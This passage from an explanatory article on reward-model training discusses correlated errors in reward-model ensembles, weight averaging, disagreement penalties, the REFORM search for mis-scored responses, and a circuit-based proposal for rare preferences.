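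This helps less when the models make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three models badly overrates 1 in 1,000 responses. If their errors are independent, all three overrate only one response in a billion. If half of each model's errors are common to all three, they all overrate about 1 in 2,000 responses, and a best-of-1,000 sample includes at least one of these 39% of the time. Common errors are likely when the models learn from the same pairs, because a gap in the data affects all of them. Using different base models should help with biases from pretraining, such as the differences between Gemma and Llama that Christian and colleagues found.

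Weight averaging combines several reward models into one, which usually requires them to have started from the same pretrained network. The developer still has to train several models but runs only one, so scoring takes no more compute than usual. However, the combined model's score doesn't show how much the original models disagreed, and that disagreement is a practical stand-in for the uncertainty that Zhu and colleagues' estimate subtracts.

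Subtracting a penalty for disagreement between reward models approximates pessimism and shares its weakness, since an excellent response of an unfamiliar kind may lose points when the models disagree about it. It may be better to use disagreement to decide what to send to judges. Zhu and colleagues similarly suggest comparing the pairs whose feature differences the data cover least. One judgement can then show whether an unfamiliar response is excellent or merely odd, a distinction the penalty doesn't make.

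### Searching for mis-scored responses

REFORM, a method presented at ACL 2026, tries to find a reward model's errors before developers train a policy that could exploit them. It uses the reward model's own scores to steer text generation towards responses that the model scores wrongly, then adds those responses to the training pairs. Developers can aim this search at faults too rare to turn up in a random sample.

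It is hard to know that a response is mis-scored, since a high score may be deserved. Either a person has to check the response, or the developer has to generate it so that its quality is known in advance, for example by making a good answer worse. Errors in either method end up in the training data. The search also covers only responses that its text generator can write, and reinforcement learning may push the policy towards others. A search leaves fewer faults to catch with new comparisons, but finding no faults doesn't prove that none remain.

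### Unusual requests

Unusual requests and preferences need separate treatment, because optimising the policy doesn't make them more common. Collecting new responses to the same prompts won't add questions about beekeeping, for example. The developer has to find the missing prompts, or users with the missing preferences, and pay for comparisons that cover them.

Liu (2025), in *Circuit-Aware Reward Training*, hypothesises that reward models contain circuits, groups of neurons that work together, which respond mainly to rare preferences and have had too little training. Liu proposes that developers find neurons that are more active on rare inputs than on common ones, alter their activity to see whether the score changes, and then create training examples that exercise the weakest circuits. Liu also states without proof a bound on the extra error for rare inputs, which shrinks as the number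 of rare training examples grows.

The paper proposes this method but reports no experiments. A first test would check whether such circuits exist in an open reward model, and whether training on examples chosen this way improves accuracy on rare requests more than training on the same number of randomly chosen examples. The method also needs an initial sample of rare inputs, which a developer could already send to judges.
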